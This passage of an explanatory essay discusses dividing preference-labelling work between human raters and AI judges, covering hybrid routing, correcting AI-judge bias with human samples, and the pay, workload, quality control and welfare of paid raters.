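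Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to where a human label is worth buying, because people may find the same comparisons hard. If an AI judge and a hurried rater are each right 55 per cent of the time, the human label costs at least a hundred times as much and is no more accurate. Miranda and colleagues (2025) addressed this with hybrid preference routing, which *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) summarises. The method considers various ways of dividing the comparisons between people and AI, predicts how good a reward model each would produce, and uses the one with the best prediction. A comparison therefore goes to a person when a human label should improve the result, whether or not the comparison looks hard. Miranda and colleagues tested the method on reward models and on picking the best of several answers. They left open whether the benefit carries over to training the language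 model itself.

Other work gets more out of each human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a method for building preference data, looks up human-labelled comparisons similar to a new one and shows them to several strong AI models as examples before they vote. A single human judgement, whether careful or careless, can therefore influence many AI votes. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, divide a fixed budget between correct answers supplied by people and people's preferences between AI-generated answers. They prove that their way of dividing the budget is the most efficient possible once there are enough data.

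*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) deals with the common case in which a developer has a few human labels and many AI ones. It defines bias as any difference between the chance that a person prefers an answer and the chance that the AI judge does. Even a small human sample can be valuable because the developer can use it to estimate this bias and correct for it. For example, if the AI judge picks the longer answer 70 per cent of the time, and people pick it 40 per cent of the time on a sample of the same comparisons, the developer can subtract 30 points from the AI's figure across the whole dataset.

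This correction depends on people making the human judgements themselves. If raters secretly took 30 per cent of their labels from the same AI judge, the developer would conclude that people prefer the longer answer 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70) instead of 40, and the measured gap would shrink from 30 points to 21. Routing makes the problem worse because it sends people the comparisons on which the AI is unreliable. If a tired contractor pastes one into a chatbot, the developer receives a doubtful AI judgement labelled as human.

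### When only the hard comparisons are left

Routing easy comparisons to AI takes work away from paid raters, much as ChatGPT took easy questions away from Stack Overflow. Raters lose less work than the 6 to 7 per cent figure suggests. Suppose 7 of every 100 comparisons are hard and each takes ten times as long as an easy one. The full set takes 93 + 70 = 163 units of time, of which the hard comparisons take 70. People who did only the hard ones would do 7 per cent of the comparisons but 43 per cent of the original work. The developer's wage bill would fall by 57 per cent rather than 93, or by less if hard comparisons require better-paid people.

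If AI takes over routine judgements, the remaining work would go mainly to specialists. Generalists paid $15 or $20 an hour have the most to lose. In the union survey, 36 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their jobs. GlobalLogic's team of raters had shrunk to roughly 1,500 by September 2025, but the reports don't establish that AI had taken over their tasks.

A paid pool may be able to keep its specialists without easy work more readily than a volunteer community can, so long as the pay is hourly and reasonably secure. Routine questions gave Stack Overflow's volunteers an easy way to start and frequent quick successes, and empty photographs may have given Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers a rest. A wage can replace much of this. Raters paid by the hour earn as much for hard comparisons as for easy ones, and a paid assessment like the one in Mercor's listing lets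 newcomers prove themselves without months of simple tasks. Katya enjoyed her first project, although every task took hours, and said it felt like having a real job. She left only because the client cancelled it. Her account is only one person's experience, so it is limited evidence.

Paid raters still need rest, however. A doctor who spends all day on close medical comparisons may become less accurate but stay for the money, so the operator couldn't rely on falling attendance to detect the problem. An experiment could test this by varying the share of easy comparisons given to paid raters and measuring their accuracy over the day.

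Easy comparisons also help the operator identify raters who are guessing, which higher pay cannot do. Most competent people agree on the answers, so the operator can use these comparisons as control questions. Disagreement on a hard comparison might mean that one rater is careless, or that both are careful and the case is close. An operator that sends people only hard cases would have to add control questions, as the Planet Hunters researchers added artificial planets, and pay several experts to establish the answers.

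### What paid raters do better

The strongest argument for paying raters is that they can be assigned work that volunteers leave undone. OpenAssistant's volunteers finished almost no conversations in Swedish, and contributors to Community Notes leave hard notes unrated. A company can hire Swedish speakers or cardiologists and ask them to complete every task, including the dull ones. GlobalLogic used this power poorly when it banned raters from skipping tasks. It gave the question about bladder cancer to a writer, although a paid pool makes it possible to send such questions to an oncologist.

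A paid workforce is also easier to train. An operator can set an entry test, run a pilot, label the data in batches, and retrain people or rewrite the guidelines when a batch is poor. Volunteers tolerate only some of this. But companies may not use the advantage. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Most managed quality well, but the effort in about 30 per cent was inadequate, and few mentioned training annotators or running a pilot. Klie and colleagues add that researchers have seldom measured how much these practices improve the data. Training also can't make up for too little time, since Wen and colleagues trained their raters with practice examples and paid extra for correct decisions.

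Payment also lets an operator choose a representative sample. Volunteers select themselves, and at OpenAssistant nearly all of those who answered the survey were men. A developer who pays raters can recruit by age, country or political view until the pool resembles the people who will use the model. Commercial pools aren't automatically representative. GlobalLogic's super raters were mostly Americans working in English, and people who need a flexible job may differ from the public in other ways. *Who Should We Listen to More?* chooses which comparisons humans label and which AI labels by how well the resulting data represent several personas. A method that minimised only the average error could save money by ignoring a small group whose tastes the AI judge predicts badly.

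Finally, some of the work is so unpleasant that few people would do it for nothing. Sawyer took a job as a writing analyst but came to spend all her time on violent and sexually explicit material from Gemini. Nobody had warned her or asked for her consent. The pressure of the timer gave her panic attacks, and she says her employer offered no mental health support. Only 23 per cent of the workers in the union survey had health insurance through their employer. Developers need somebody to check such material before the public sees it, and paying people to do this is fairer than hoping for volunteers. But $16 an hour does not make up for the harm, and raters who are not allowed to skip tasks have less protection than volunteers, who can close the page.
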